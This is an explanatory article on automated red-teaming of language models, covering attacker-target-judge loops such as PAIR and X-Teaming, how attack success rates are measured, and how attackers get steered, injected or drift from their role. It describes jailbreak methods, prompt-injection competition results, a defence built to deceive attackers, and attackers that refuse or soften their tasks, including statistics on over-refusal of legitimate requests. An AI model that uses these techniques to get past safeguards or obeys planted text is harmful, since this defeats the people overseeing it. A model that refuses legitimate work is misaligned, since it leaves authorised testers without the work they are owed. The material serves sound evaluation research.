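# Can the attacker model be manipulated during automated red-teaming, and can the score still be trusted?

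## How an automated red-teaming run works and what its score means

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find out how it fails. Testers of large language models most often look for jailbreaks, which are prompts or conversations that get the model to produce material its safety training should have blocked, such as usable instructions for a crime. Manual testing is slow and costly, so developers now leave part of it to other language models. In automated red-teaming, one model writes the attacks, another receives them, and a third component decides whether each attack worked.

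The attacker is the language model, together with the program around it, that writes the attacks. The target is the model or application under test. The judge is the model or rule that decides whether an attempt succeeded. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts, or of goals, that the judge counts as successes. The attacker improves its prompts by reading the target's replies, and those replies can also mislead it. A low ASR may therefore not mean that the target is safe, although readers tend to take it that way.

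### One run, from goal to stop

PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) is the simplest loop to learn from, an early method that later ones extend or use as a baseline. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) gave PAIR a list of harmful goals, one of which was to get the target to write a phishing email that tricks people into handing over their login details. A run on that goal goes as follows.

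1. The tester writes the goal into the attacker's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any conversation starts. The same prompt explains the task, shows sample attacks, and suggests one line of persuasion: role-play, logical appeal or an appeal to authority.
2. The attacker writes a first candidate prompt. It might ask the target to play a security trainer who needs a realistic specimen. Next to the prompt it writes a short note on how this candidate improves on earlier ones.
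3. The program sends the candidate, without the note, to the target. The target has no memory of earlier rounds, so each candidate reaches it as the opening of a new conversation. It replies.
4. The judge reads the prompt and the reply and returns a score, 1 for a jailbreak and 0 for anything else.
5. On a 1, the program returns the winning prompt and stops. On a 0, it adds the prompt, the reply and the score to the attacker's history, and the attacker writes a revised prompt.
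6. If no 1 has come after a fixed number of rounds, the run ends as a failure.

For each goal, Chao and colleagues ran thirty of these loops in parallel for up to three rounds, for a maximum of ninety queries. Their judge was Llama Guard, an open model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. PAIR succeeded on 88% of 100 goals against Vicuna-13B, 48% against GPT-4 and none against Claude 2. Those target models are long out of date, but newer systems still use the loop.

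Llama Guard was both the in-loop judge and the final judge in that experiment. An in-loop judge's verdicts go back to the attacker during the run and decide whether it continues or stops. The final judge's verdicts make up the reported score. PAIR used one model for both, which is common and saves compute, but means that the same mistakes affect both the search and the score.

### What later attackers added

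Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) turned PAIR's single chain into a search tree in *Tree of Attacks*. In their method, TAP, the attacker writes several variants at each step, and an evaluator model prunes the weak ones both before and after they are sent to the target. The researchers also read the target's outputs by hand to check the automatic verdicts.

*Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues, 2024) describes GOAT, a system built at Meta. Its attacker model holds a conversation with the target, of up to five turns in the paper's tests. Before each message, the attacker writes an observation about the target's last reply, a thought about its progress and a choice of strategy. GOAT has no judge during the conversation; an external judge scores it afterwards.

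PAIR, TAP and GOAT are older methods that testers still run as baselines. *X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) splits the attacker into a planner, a message writer, a verifier that scores each of the target's replies from 1 to 5, and an optimizer that rewrites a message when the score drops. If the score holds steady or rises, the conversation moves to the next phase of the plan. A score of 5 ends it as a success. The verifier, GPT-4o, also supplied the reported attack success rate (ASR). Rahman and colleagues found that its verdicts agreed with those of a separate classifier from the HarmBench benchmark 84.5% of the time.

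Tool-using attackers run commands, browse pages or call other software as well as writing messages, so they also read whatever those tools return.

### What the attacker reads, and who controls it

A language model's only information about a test is its context, the text it receives before writing its next output. *MTSA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the attacker's context at turn h as {x, q₁, r₁, …, qₕ₋₁, rₕ₋₁}, where x is the goal, each q is a prompt the attacker sent and each r is a reply from the target. At the seventh turn, the context therefore contains six replies. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that splits multi-turn attacks into interchangeable modules, adds the attack strategy and the earlier scores. The full list below also includes tools and the attacker's own notes.

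| Item in the attacker's context | Who writes it | Can the target or its environment control it? |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Tester | No |
| Instructions, sample attacks, attack plan | Tester or a planning model | No at the start; indirectly if the planner revises the plan after reading replies, as in X-Teaming |
| Past prompts and notes | Attacker | Indirectly, since the attacker wrote them after reading earlier replies |
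| Target replies | Target | Yes |
| Scores and other feedback | In-loop judge | Indirectly, since the judge scores the target's text |
| Tool output (web pages, files, command results) | Environment around the target | Yes |

The target can influence everything in the attacker's context except the goal and the original instructions, which make up a smaller share of that context as the conversation grows. To counter this, GOAT's program restates the goal next to every new reply.

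A tester could close the main channel for manipulating the attacker by having it write all its prompts in advance and ignore the replies. This would probably weaken the attack. Zhang and colleagues compared five multi-turn methods under the same small budget, counting an attack as successful only when three judges agreed. Against GPT-4o, the two methods that write each prompt in response to the conversation so far, Crescendo and X-Teaming, had success rates of 67.3% and 59.8%. The three that plan their prompts beforehand had rates between 17.6% and 44.7%. The methods differ in other ways too, and Zhang and colleagues say only that better use of the target's responses may explain the gap. Still, an attacker that uses the target's replies to improve its prompts can probably also be manipulated through them.

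### What the success rate measures

Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, define the ASR in a way that keeps the judge in view:

ASR(E) = (1/N) · Σ E(xᵢ, M(xᵢ))

Here N is the number of attack attempts, xᵢ is the i-th attack prompt, M(xᵢ) is the reply of the target M, and E is the judge, which returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. The ASR is the average of those verdicts. It depends on both M and E, so changing the judge can change the ASR even if every prompt and reply stays the same. Zhang and colleagues saw the rate for X-Teaming against GPT-4o fall from 87.9% to 72.6% when they required three judges to agree instead of using the method's own judge. Neither figure is the true rate, because requiring unanimity rejects some real successes along with the false ones.

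The score also depends on the unit being counted. PAIR reports the share of goals broken, where a goal is broken if any of up to ninety queries succeeds. Pavlova and colleagues report ASR@10, the share of goals for which at least one of ten conversations produced an unsafe reply, and give 97% for Llama 3.1 and 88% for GPT-4-Turbo. A target that fails in 20% of single conversations will fail at least once in ten independent ones about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰), so two reports on the same target can give very different scores and both be correct.

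The ASR also depends on the search budget. Zhang and colleagues measured an ASR of 56.6% when X-Teaming could have up to 50 interactions with GPT-5 per goal, and 31.8% when it had 10 interactions and no restarts. An ASR means very little unless the reader also knows the judge, the unit and the budget.

### The attacker's success test and true success

*Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProAct, a defence designed to fool attackers, but its formal set-up is useful well beyond that defence. It defines two scoring functions over the target's replies. S_j is the attack system's internal test of whether it has succeeded. S_g is the ground truth, which is 1 if the reply really violates the safety guidelines and 0 if it does not. The attacker has no access to S_g, so it searches for prompts that make S_j large and relies on the two scores agreeing.

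S_j and S_g can disagree in two ways. If S_j = 0 and S_g = 1, the attacker has broken the target but its test missed it, so the attacker carries on or gives up. If S_j = 1 and S_g = 0, the test has counted a harmless reply as a success. ProAct aims for the second case by choosing replies to maximise the expected value of S_j · (1 − S_g), a product that equals 1 only in that case.

In PAIR and X-Teaming, S_j is the in-loop judge. GOAT has no in-loop judge, but its attacker writes an assessment of its own progress at each turn, which can also be false. The final judge is another approximation of S_g, and the effect of a false success on the score depends on whether the final judge and the in-loop judge are the same model.

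Suppose the target answers the phishing request with a block of meaningless code and claims that the email is inside. The in-loop judge returns 1, and the run stops in round two. If the same verdict goes into the report, the ASR includes a success that never happened. If a separate, more careful final judge reads the transcript instead, the attempt counts as a failure, although the attacker had rounds left and might have got the real email in round three. The ASR can then be too low. This is more dangerous for anyone relying on the test than an ASR that is too high, because the transcript contains no harmful reply and the target looks robust.

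### Telling adaptation from steering

Some of the target's influence on the attacker is legitimate, because a good attacker uses refusals to learn what failed. Zhao and colleagues looked at PAIR attacks that eventually got past an input filter, which blocks suspicious prompts before the target answers. Only 12% succeeded at the first step, so most failed at least once before getting through. The cumulative share rose to 36% by the third step, 80% by the fourth and 100% by the fifth. It reached 100% because the analysis included only attacks that eventually succeeded, so that figure doesn't measure the filter's strength. Zhao and colleagues take the delay as evidence that the refusals guided the attacker. This is plausible, but repeated tries without any learning would also produce some rise in the cumulative share.

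Steering is something else. It is influence from the target or its environment that takes the attacker off its assigned goal or gives it a false belief about its progress. A tester can check a suspect reply with a substitution:

1. Confirm that the reply does not in fact fulfil the goal. An attacker that stops after a real success has done its job.
2. Go back to the point just before the attacker read the reply, and put a plain refusal in its place. Leave the rest of the context alone, apart from any score, which the in-loop judge must now give to the refusal.
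3. Let the attacker continue, several times over if its output varies from run to run, and see whether it goes on pursuing the goal.

If the attacker keeps going after the refusal but stopped or strayed from its goal after the original reply, the reply steered it. The block of code in the phishing example clearly fails this check. Suppose instead that the target declines to write the email but offers to explain how phishing works, and the attacker then asks for an annotated example for a training course. The attacker is adapting, because it has changed its tactics but kept its goal, and it would also have kept that goal after a bare refusal.

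If the attacker gives up in both versions, the problem is in the attacker itself. Chao and colleagues found that PAIR performed worse in runs of more than 50 rounds because the attacker got stuck in a generation loop. Replacing one of the target's replies with a refusal would probably not break the loop, and nothing in their account suggests that the target's wording caused it.

Substituting a reply works best for detecting sudden changes, such as when the attacker stops, changes the subject or takes on a new role. If the attacker drifts from its goal over ten turns, there may be no single reply that caused it, and the tester has to replace a whole series of replies and compare the results. The check will also pass a refusal as harmless if it gives a false reason but leaves the attacker on its goal, even though the attacker may waste its budget fixing the wrong problem.

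### Where steering comes from

A target's operator who wants attacks to fail may deliberately steer the attacker with replies that exploit its success test, as Zhao and colleagues do. A tester who runs an automated attack against a product with such a defence measures both the target's resistance and the defence's effect on the attacker, perhaps without knowing that the defence exists.

A second source is text from third parties, which reaches the attacker model through its tools or through material that the target quotes. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (Xu and Parhi, 2025) describes PoisonedRAG, an attack on systems that look up documents and paste them into a model's prompt. Someone plants a false passage in the document store, the system retrieves it, and the model may then name Bill Gates as the chief executive of Apple. An attacker model that reads a web page or a file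 during a test is exposed in the same way, even if whoever wrote the text wasn't thinking of red-teaming.

The target can also steer the attacker by accident, which is called drift. Both are usually chat models, and a long exchange with a polite, cautious target may lead the attacker to adopt the same tone or even the same role. Because drift is unplanned, a tester cannot rule it out by trusting the target's operator or by cutting the attacker off from the web.

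## Choosing an attacker model and finding the weaknesses it shares with the target

Attacker and target are usually both language models, and sometimes the same one, so a tester may suspect that whatever misleads the target would also mislead the attacker. This suspicion rests on the claims that all language models read instructions and data in one stream of text, that models from one family or with similar training share weaknesses, and that a safety-trained attacker may refuse its task or carry out a milder version of it. The evidence is fairly good for the first and third claims and mixed for the second. Even without being steered, an attacker may be too weak for its target, which can lower the score as much as steering can.

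### Instructions and data in one stream

A chat model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any outside text as one sequence. Markers show where each part begins, but the model learns which parts to obey only through training, so it may still follow an order that appears in an email. In a prompt injection, someone exploits this by placing instructions in material that the model is supposed to treat as data. An attacker model reads the target's replies in the same sequence as its own instructions, so in principle it has the same weakness.

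Two large public competitions suggest that no current model is immune to indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which 464 people planted instructions in emails, files and web pages that 13 models read while doing ordinary work. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the model both carried out a specified harmful action and hid this from the user. About 272,000 attempts produced 8,648 successes, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models date from 2025. The organiser, the security company Gray Swan, has since held several more rounds, up to August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition, with 1.8 million attempts against 22 models.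 Planted text worked in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

The same attack text often works on many models. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 nearly identical attacks that presented the situation as a simulation with a fake control panel. Between them, these attacks worked on nine models and in 21 of 41 scenarios. The researchers also reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, but none of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. Text that misleads a strong model is therefore likely to mislead a less robust attacker model too.

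Forty-four attacks is a small sample, and the transfer rates are probably inflated because participants could adapt a trick that had worked on one model for use on another. The competitions show that models obey planted text, but not why they do. The single stream is a plausible cause, but a gap common to all developers' safety training would produce much the same behavior.

### Blind spots within a family

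Related models seem to have similar weaknesses. In the earlier competition, models from the same provider, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, had similar patterns of vulnerability. In the later one, attacks that had broken Claude Sonnet 4.5 were the only ones from another model to succeed more than 10% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks that had broken GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 succeeded only 1% to 5% of the time. Belonging to the same model family may explain this, but Sonnet was also among the most robust models, so the attacks that broke it were probably strong ones. Attacks that had broken Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker member of the family, did not pass 10% on Opus, so an attack's strength may matter more than whether it worked on a related model.

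Shared factual mistakes also matter. If the target gives faulty instructions for a crime and the attacker makes the same mistake, the attacker will wrongly count the attempt as a success. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose randomly among the three wrong options. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

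A shared company raised agreement by about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on the Hugging Face data. A shared base architecture raised it by about 8 points on the Hugging Face data. On HELM, one standard deviation of extra accuracy in either model raised agreement by more than twice as much as a shared company did. Two strong models from rival companies may therefore share more errors than expected, so a tester who changes provider gains less independence.

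Later studies make this picture less certain:

- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. It defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, so some correlation would appear between forecasters with nothing in common. Two people who always answer 50% would have perfectly correlated errors.
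- *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence. One of its comparisons had only 12 questions that both models got wrong, and the result was not statistically significant.
- Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, examined 24 models and found that the largest shared pattern, beyond overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters. It depended on a single small model. After a correction for guessing, only a marginal excess remained, which Ali linked to that model and two pairs of near-duplicates.

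Models that share a tendency to pick option B would also agree more often on wrong answers, so the figures from Kim and colleagues may partly reflect test-taking habits. The safest conclusion is that near-identical models share errors, but it is unclear how far this extends to unrelated models. Wrong exam answers are also only indirect evidence of susceptibility to manipulation.

Kour, Zwerdling and colleagues at IBM (2025) tested more directly whether red-teaming results depend on how closely the attacker and target are related. In *Exploring Straightforward Methods for Automatic Conversational Red-Teaming*, four models attacked one another and themselves in five-turn conversations on 100 harmful goals. A judge scored each reply from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful), and the table gives each conversation's highest score, averaged across conversations.

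| Attacker | Target: Llama 2 13B | Target: Llama 2 70B | Target: GPT-3.5 Turbo | Target: Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 1.26 | 1.31 | 1.34 | 1.64 |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.29 | 1.46 | 1.40 | 1.89 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.15 | 1.28 | 1.59 | 1.92 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1.35 | 1.52 | 1.83 | 2.64 |

Mixtral was the best attacker against every target. For Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the second-best attacker was the target model itself. Kour and colleagues concluded that they had insufficient evidence of a same-model advantage, but the table contains a hint of one. After adjusting for each attacker's average strength and each target's average weakness, all four same-model scores are 0.1 to 0.3 points higher than expected. The table covers only four models, all of them now old, and a pattern in so few could easily be chance.

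Even a clear advantage would only mean that a model is good at attacking its own kind. A tester worried about manipulation needs to know whether its own kind can also steer it more easily, which Kour and colleagues did not measure.

### When the attacker refuses its own task

Safety training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, and an instruction to jailbreak another model looks like one. The resulting refusals are a weakness the attacker and target share even if nobody manipulates either model.

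Nathanson, Matuszek and Williams (2026), in *Scaling Patterns in Adversarial Alignment*, ran 6,000 conversations of up to five turns between models of 0.6 to 120 billion parameters. The attackers received 30 harmful tasks, and three judge models scored the results. The attacker refused in 1,316 conversations (22%), which the researchers dropped from the main analysis. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 59% of the time, while Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct refused 0.3% of the time. Model size alone did not explain the variation in refusal rates.

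Attackers that refused more often caused less harm, with a rank correlation of −0.927 (−1 would mean exactly opposite rankings). Nathanson and colleagues see refusal as a protective mechanism. Refusal is welcome when a criminal is using the model, but in a safety test it hides the target's failures. Part of the correlation may be automatic, because a refusal ended the run.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) found a similar split between families when one model played both attacker and target. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused to write 25.27% of its attacks, while Qwen models did not refuse. A version of the Llama model with weakened safety training refused 7.21%. The 25% and 59% figures for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct come from different prompts and counting methods, so testers have to measure the refusal rate in their own set-up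 rather than rely on a published one.

The score depends on how the tester counts the attacker's refusals. For example, an attacker might refuse 22 of its 100 attempts and send the other 78 to a target that fails in half of them, or 39. The attack success rate (ASR) is 39% if refusals count as failed attacks and 50% if the tester leaves them out. The 50% figure describes the target better, unless the attacker refused mainly on the goals where the target is weakest. A careful report would give both figures and the number of refusals.

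Refusals are easy to miscount. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) describes 400 runs in which four models tried to break into a deliberately insecure system. An earlier draft reported a 42% refusal rate for Claude, but the final version withdrew the figure because those "refusals" were capacity failures at the provider. No refusal continued after a single reminder that the test was authorised.

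Such a reminder may not always be enough. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 legitimate conversations from a sanctioned cyber defence competition and found that models refused 12.2% of requests. The most safety-focused model refused 19.5%. An attacker's instructions are full of words such as "exploit" and "payload". Models refused prompts with such words 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for prompts with the same meaning but without those words, even where the user had explicitly stated that they were authorised.

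Softening is harder to detect than refusal. An attacker told to get working malware might ask only for a general account of how malware spreads. The target answers, the judge compares the answer with the original goal and returns 0, and the transcript looks like an ordinary failed attack. Nathanson and colleagues looked for explicit refusal or avoidance, so they could have counted a milder request as a real attempt. The studies of refusal therefore don't measure how often attackers soften their tasks. To find out, a tester has to compare a sample of attack prompts with the assigned goals.

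### The capability gap

A willing attacker may still lack the ability to break the target. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured how much this ability matters across more than 600 attacker-target pairs in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. An earlier version, *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, covered more than 500 pairs.

The researchers used 22 attackers with no effective safety training, so that refusals would not distort the comparison, and 29 targets with their normal safeguards. The attackers ran PAIR, TAP and two other methods on 50 harmful requests, with up to about 25 attempts per request. A separate judge read every reply after the run. For each attacker-target pair, the researchers kept the ASR of whichever method worked best.

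Their measure of capability was the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from mathematics to law and psychology. If a is the attacker's score and t the target's, both between 0 and 1, the capability gap is

δ = logit(a) − logit(t), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The logit stretches the two ends of the scale. An improvement from 0.89 to 0.99 counts for much more than one from 0.20 to 0.30, which seems right for an exam that a very able model has almost mastered. The gap is positive if the attacker is the more capable model and negative if the target is. For each target, the researchers then fitted a straight line:

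logit(ASR) = k · δ + b

The line becomes an S-shaped curve when converted back into ordinary percentages. The median trend had k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. The table below applies this trend to one target with a score of 0.80.

| Attacker's MMLU-Pro score | Capability gap δ | Predicted ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | −1.79 | 2% |
| 0.62 | −0.90 | 9% |
| 0.80 | 0 | 31% |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 65% |

The strongest attacker in Panfilov and colleagues' study scored about 0.62, so the last two rows extrapolate the curve to stronger attackers. The target is the same in every row. A tester with the weakest attacker would report an ASR of 2% and might call the target safe, although a stronger attacker would probably succeed on most goals. Success falls sharply once the target is more capable than the attacker, so a low ASR may then be mostly due to the attacker's weakness.

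Nathanson and colleagues found something similar with a cruder measure, the ratio of attacker size to target size. The logarithm of that ratio correlated with average harm at r = 0.51, so it accounts for about a quarter of the variation between pairs. Harm scores also varied more between attackers than between targets (a variance of 0.180 against 0.097), so the choice of attacker affected the result at least as much as the choice of target. These results are correlational, and large models differ from small ones in many ways besides size.

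Four early Llama models did not fit the curve. They resisted attackers far more capable than themselves, probably because of unusually heavy safety training, and Panfilov and colleagues excluded them from the median trend. A low ASR against a strong attacker can therefore mean that the target is robust. MMLU-Pro is also only a proxy for attacking ability. Attack success correlated most strongly with its social-science sections, and the researchers speculate that models skilled at persuasion and psychological insight make good attackers.

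Training can produce an attacker that is better than its exam scores suggest. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained an attacker against a target that was learning to resist it. The attacker reached an ASR of nearly 56% against Qwen2.5-7B with ten prompts per goal and no iterative search, which was comparable to PAIR and TAP. As expected, the target it trained against resisted it relatively well. If a developer trains a model against one attacker and then tests it with the same attacker, a low ASR is little evidence that the model would resist other attackers.

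A specialised attacker may also learn to get high scores from its judge without finding a real weakness. *GPT-Red* (2026), which trains another attacker through self-play, rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden material and only ask the target to translate it. Without this filter, the attacker could get a high score for content it had supplied itself.

The curve applies to jailbreaks by language models and may not hold for prompt injection. Dziemian and colleagues found a weak negative correlation between a model's capability and its vulnerability to planted instructions (r = −0.31, p = 0.3), which with 13 models could not be distinguished from chance. The attackers in that study were human, and the provider's training methods seemed to matter more than capability. A very capable attacker model may therefore be excellent at breaking targets and still obey instructions planted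 for it.

### From a shared weakness to a steered run

A shared weakness makes steering possible, but it does not show that steering happens in a given run. In the competitions, skilled people wrote text solely to hijack a model. They could see the conversation the model would read and knew exactly which action they wanted, yet about 97% of attempts in the later competition failed. An ordinary target's refusal is not written to hijack the attacker. To find out whether it steered the attacker anyway, you have to examine the run itself or use the test that swaps a suspect reply for a plain refusal.

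Some testers will argue that an automated attacker is already well protected because it receives its goal repeatedly, often starts afresh, and makes many attempts, so one misleading reply can't do much damage. Some evidence supports this. Kour and colleagues put the goal into every prompt to the attacker, much as GOAT does. In the PAIR runs of Panfilov and colleagues, each goal got five separate streams of five rounds, and no stream could see the others' history, so a false belief in one could not spread to another.

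Panfilov and colleagues also tested the effect of a poor in-loop judge by running PAIR with two fixed attackers and changing only that judge. The share of goals broken in 25 attempts stayed nearly constant. When they counted only the prompt that the in-loop judge ranked highest, the ASR rose with the judge's ability. A poor in-loop judge therefore made it harder to pick out the successful attack but did not stop the attacker from finding it. This is largely because the final judge evaluated all 25 replies and the run continued regardless of the in-loop judge's verdict. In a system that stops at the first apparent success, as the original PAIR does, one false report of success can end the search for that stream.

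But nobody in that experiment was trying to mislead the attacker. Weak judges make scattered errors, while a target with a deceptive defence would push every verdict in the same direction. Suppose accidental steering ruins 30% of streams independently. All five streams for a goal would then be ruined about 0.2% of the time (0.3⁵). If the target instead gives every stream the same misleading reply, running five streams gives no more protection than running one.

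A fixed goal does not fully protect the attacker model either. The models in the injection competitions also had a task from their user, and planted text still led some of them away from it. Repeating the goal probably helps, but none of these studies compared steering with and without the repetition. Resets force any attack that depends on a long conversation to start again. These measures are therefore a reasonable answer to accidental, one-off steering, but a weak one to a cause that is present in every attempt.

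### Which attacker to choose

If the tester can use only one attacker, a model from a different family than the target is the better default. Using the target as its own attacker is convenient, and the IBM scores are consistent with a small advantage, but it carries the greatest risk of shared errors because the evidence of overlap is strongest for near-duplicate models. Using two attackers from different families lets the tester check whether the target's low score depends on the attacker, although agreement between them is weaker evidence if both are strong models that make the same mistakes.

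A weak attacker costs little to run, and if it breaks the target, the weakness is real as long as the judge is right. Its failures, however, are weak evidence that the target is safe. It is useful for checking after each update that old attacks still fail, and for estimating what an unskilled adversary could do with a similar model. A low ASR is reassuring only if the attacker is at least as capable as the target or has succeeded against comparable targets. The developer of the most capable model has no stronger attacker to use, so specialised attackers and human testers become more important, though Panfilov and colleagues predict that humans will also become less effective as models improve.

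Kour and colleagues found that some off-the-shelf models could act as attackers without special training. Of the four models, Mixtral had the weakest safeguards and performed best. Other models refuse so often that they are useless as attackers. A model without safety training refuses much less often but has other problems. In the study by Panfilov and colleagues, almost all such attackers scored lower on a test of instruction-following than the original models, by as much as 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though their exam scores barely changed. Some initially answered the harmful question themselves instead of attacking the target. Attackers without safety training may also be easier to manipulate, because safety training probably helps a model resist planted instructions, though these experiments did not test that.

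A short trial can be a better guide to choosing an attacker than a model's reputation. The tester gives each candidate the real instructions and a sample of the real goals, and counts refusals, softened requests and technical errors separately. The tester then runs the willing candidates against a target with known weaknesses. If a candidate cannot break that target, its results should not be the basis for a claim that another target is safe.

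## When the attacker drifts from its task without anyone intending it

Even an attacker model that doesn't refuse its task and is capable of breaking its target can drift from that task partway through a conversation. The attacker and the target both read the same growing transcript, and each tends to continue the patterns in it, so a small lapse by either one can change what both write afterwards.

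### How a small lapse grows

*SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026), which presents a system for generating dialogues between language models, gives a short example. One model played a client worried about money, and the other played a casual conversation partner. The client asked how to make sense of its investment options, and the partner suggested starting with some goals. The client then asked whether the partner had thought about creating a budget, which was advice the partner should have been giving. The partner agreed without pointing out the mix-up. Several messages later, the client was offering emotional support, and the partner thanked it.

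The client's lapse stayed in the transcript, so from then on both models had an example of the client acting as adviser. A human would probably have objected, but the partner model agreed, which added a second example.

Anthropic reported a more extreme case in the system card it released with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. When two copies of the model were left to talk freely, they moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to spiritual phrases and silence. The same thing happened within 50 turns in about 13% of the automated safety tests, where the models had specific tasks or roles. In one test, an auditor (Anthropic's word for the attacker) was trying to draw out dangerous reward-seeking. Claude began with plans for a criminal network and ended with lines of Buddhist verse, by which point the conversation no longer tested for reward-seeking. The published excerpt contains only Claude's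 messages, so it is unclear whether the auditor drifted too or tried to bring the conversation back.

*Claude Finds God*, an interview with the Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish, discusses a feedback loop as the explanation: training gives the model a slight tendency towards warmth, which grows as each copy reflects it back. Bowman said this was about right. An interviewer objected that such a loop should make the conversations more and more manic, yet they eventually calm down. Fish agreed that they pass through distinct phases and said the causes remain uncertain. The loop probably explains why conversations between models go to extremes, but it doesn't predict which extreme.

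### Why a model loses its role

Luo and Laban offer three hypotheses, which could all be true. One concerns how messages are labelled. Chat software marks each message as the user's or the assistant's, and a chat model learns to continue as the assistant. When two models talk, each model's transcript should label its own messages "assistant" and its partner's "user". If both models get the same labelled transcript, one of them gets its partner's messages labelled as its own and may continue in the partner's role.

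Training could have a similar effect. Developers train chat models to be helpful assistants, and much less often to act as a user who makes requests, objects or withholds information. A model in the user's role may revert to advising and reassuring, especially after reading many messages from a partner that does the same. The remaining hypothesis is a feedback loop, in which each model treats the other's lapses as the new norm for the conversation.

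Their remedy is to mark each message as the model's own or its partner's. The program stores the history as pairs (sₖ, cₖ), where sₖ is the speaker of message k and cₖ is its text. Before model i writes, the program replaces every speaker's name with a label:

φᵢ(sₖ) = SELF if sₖ = i, and PARTNER otherwise

Marking the history leaves the text and order of the messages unchanged. Luo and Laban tested this on all nine pairings of GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus. Human readers found that a model had taken on its partner's role in 9% to 82% of conversations with an ordinary history, depending on the pairing, and in none with the marked history.

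This small change produced a very large improvement, but the improvement may not carry over to other systems. The ordinary history may have contained the labelling fault that the remedy fixes. If so, an attack program that already labels its messages correctly would gain much less. A larger study at Salesforce gives some reason to expect this.

### The echoing study

*Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) defines echoing as a model abandoning its assigned identity and taking on its partner's. The study paired 22 configurations of a customer model with three of a seller model, for 66 combinations. Each side had its own instructions, tools and private scoring rule. The pairs booked hotel rooms, traded cars, bought industrial supplies, or played patient and doctor. The study covered more than 2,500 conversations, with at least ten runs per configuration and at most about twelve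 turns per model.

GPT-4o checked each completed conversation for echoing and reported whether either model had lost its role, which one, and in which message it first happened. Its instructions described both roles and listed typical signs, such as a customer who confirms a booking or says "our hotel offers". In one flagged conversation, the hotel model confirmed a room for Mr Smith. The customer model replied by confirming the same room to the hotel and saying it looked forward to welcoming Mr Smith.

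In the three commercial domains, echoing rates ranged from about 5% to 70% depending on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest rates, 64% to 73% depending on the domain, while GPT-5 stayed between 2% and 10%. GPT-4o echoed in 58% of car sales but only 17% of supply purchases. Models that reason before answering averaged 32.8%, compared with 37.7% for the others, and more reasoning effort made almost no difference. Explicitly instructing the model to represent only the customer's interests did not solve the problem. Rates were much lower in the medical conversations, though the smaller Llama model still reached 30%. All the models tested are from 2025 or earlier.

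The echoing rates depend heavily on which model is the judge. GPT-4o agreed with human reviewers on 91.1% of 150 conversations, but on a separate sample it found echoing in 28.0% of conversations, while GPT-4.1 found it in 46.2%. The study is better evidence that echoing is common, and that models differ greatly, than for any particular percentage.

Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average. Shekkizhar and colleagues suspect that the original instructions lose influence as the conversation grows. Another possible explanation is that conversations averaged only about nine turns, so the two sides were often closing the deal at turn seven or eight, and the seller's confirmations are easy to copy. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 seldom echoed, but when they did it was around turn three or four, so a red-teamer can't rely on stopping before turn seven to prevent echoing.

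About 93% of all conversations ended in a completed deal, and the researchers looked for echoing only in those. An evaluation based only on whether the deal was completed would have missed every case of echoing they counted.

The best remedy they found was a structured reply. Each model had to fill in two fields, one for its role and one for its message, and the program passed only the message to the other side. Echoing fell to 9% across 24 configurations of GPT and Claude Sonnet models. This figure is not comparable with the 70%, which came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers did not test the Gemini models with structured replies because those models had trouble combining them with tools. Some of the remaining 9% may be false alarms. In Luo and Laban's experiment, a judge model flagged 3% to 24% of the conversations with marked histories, and human readers rejected all of those flags.

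The Salesforce results also bear on the label hypothesis. Each model kept its own version of the history, and the published code for one experiment stores a model's own messages under "assistant". If the other experiments did the same, many models echoed even though their messages were labelled correctly. Correct labels are easy to provide and worth having, but they probably don't remove the effect of training.

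### What carries over to red-teaming

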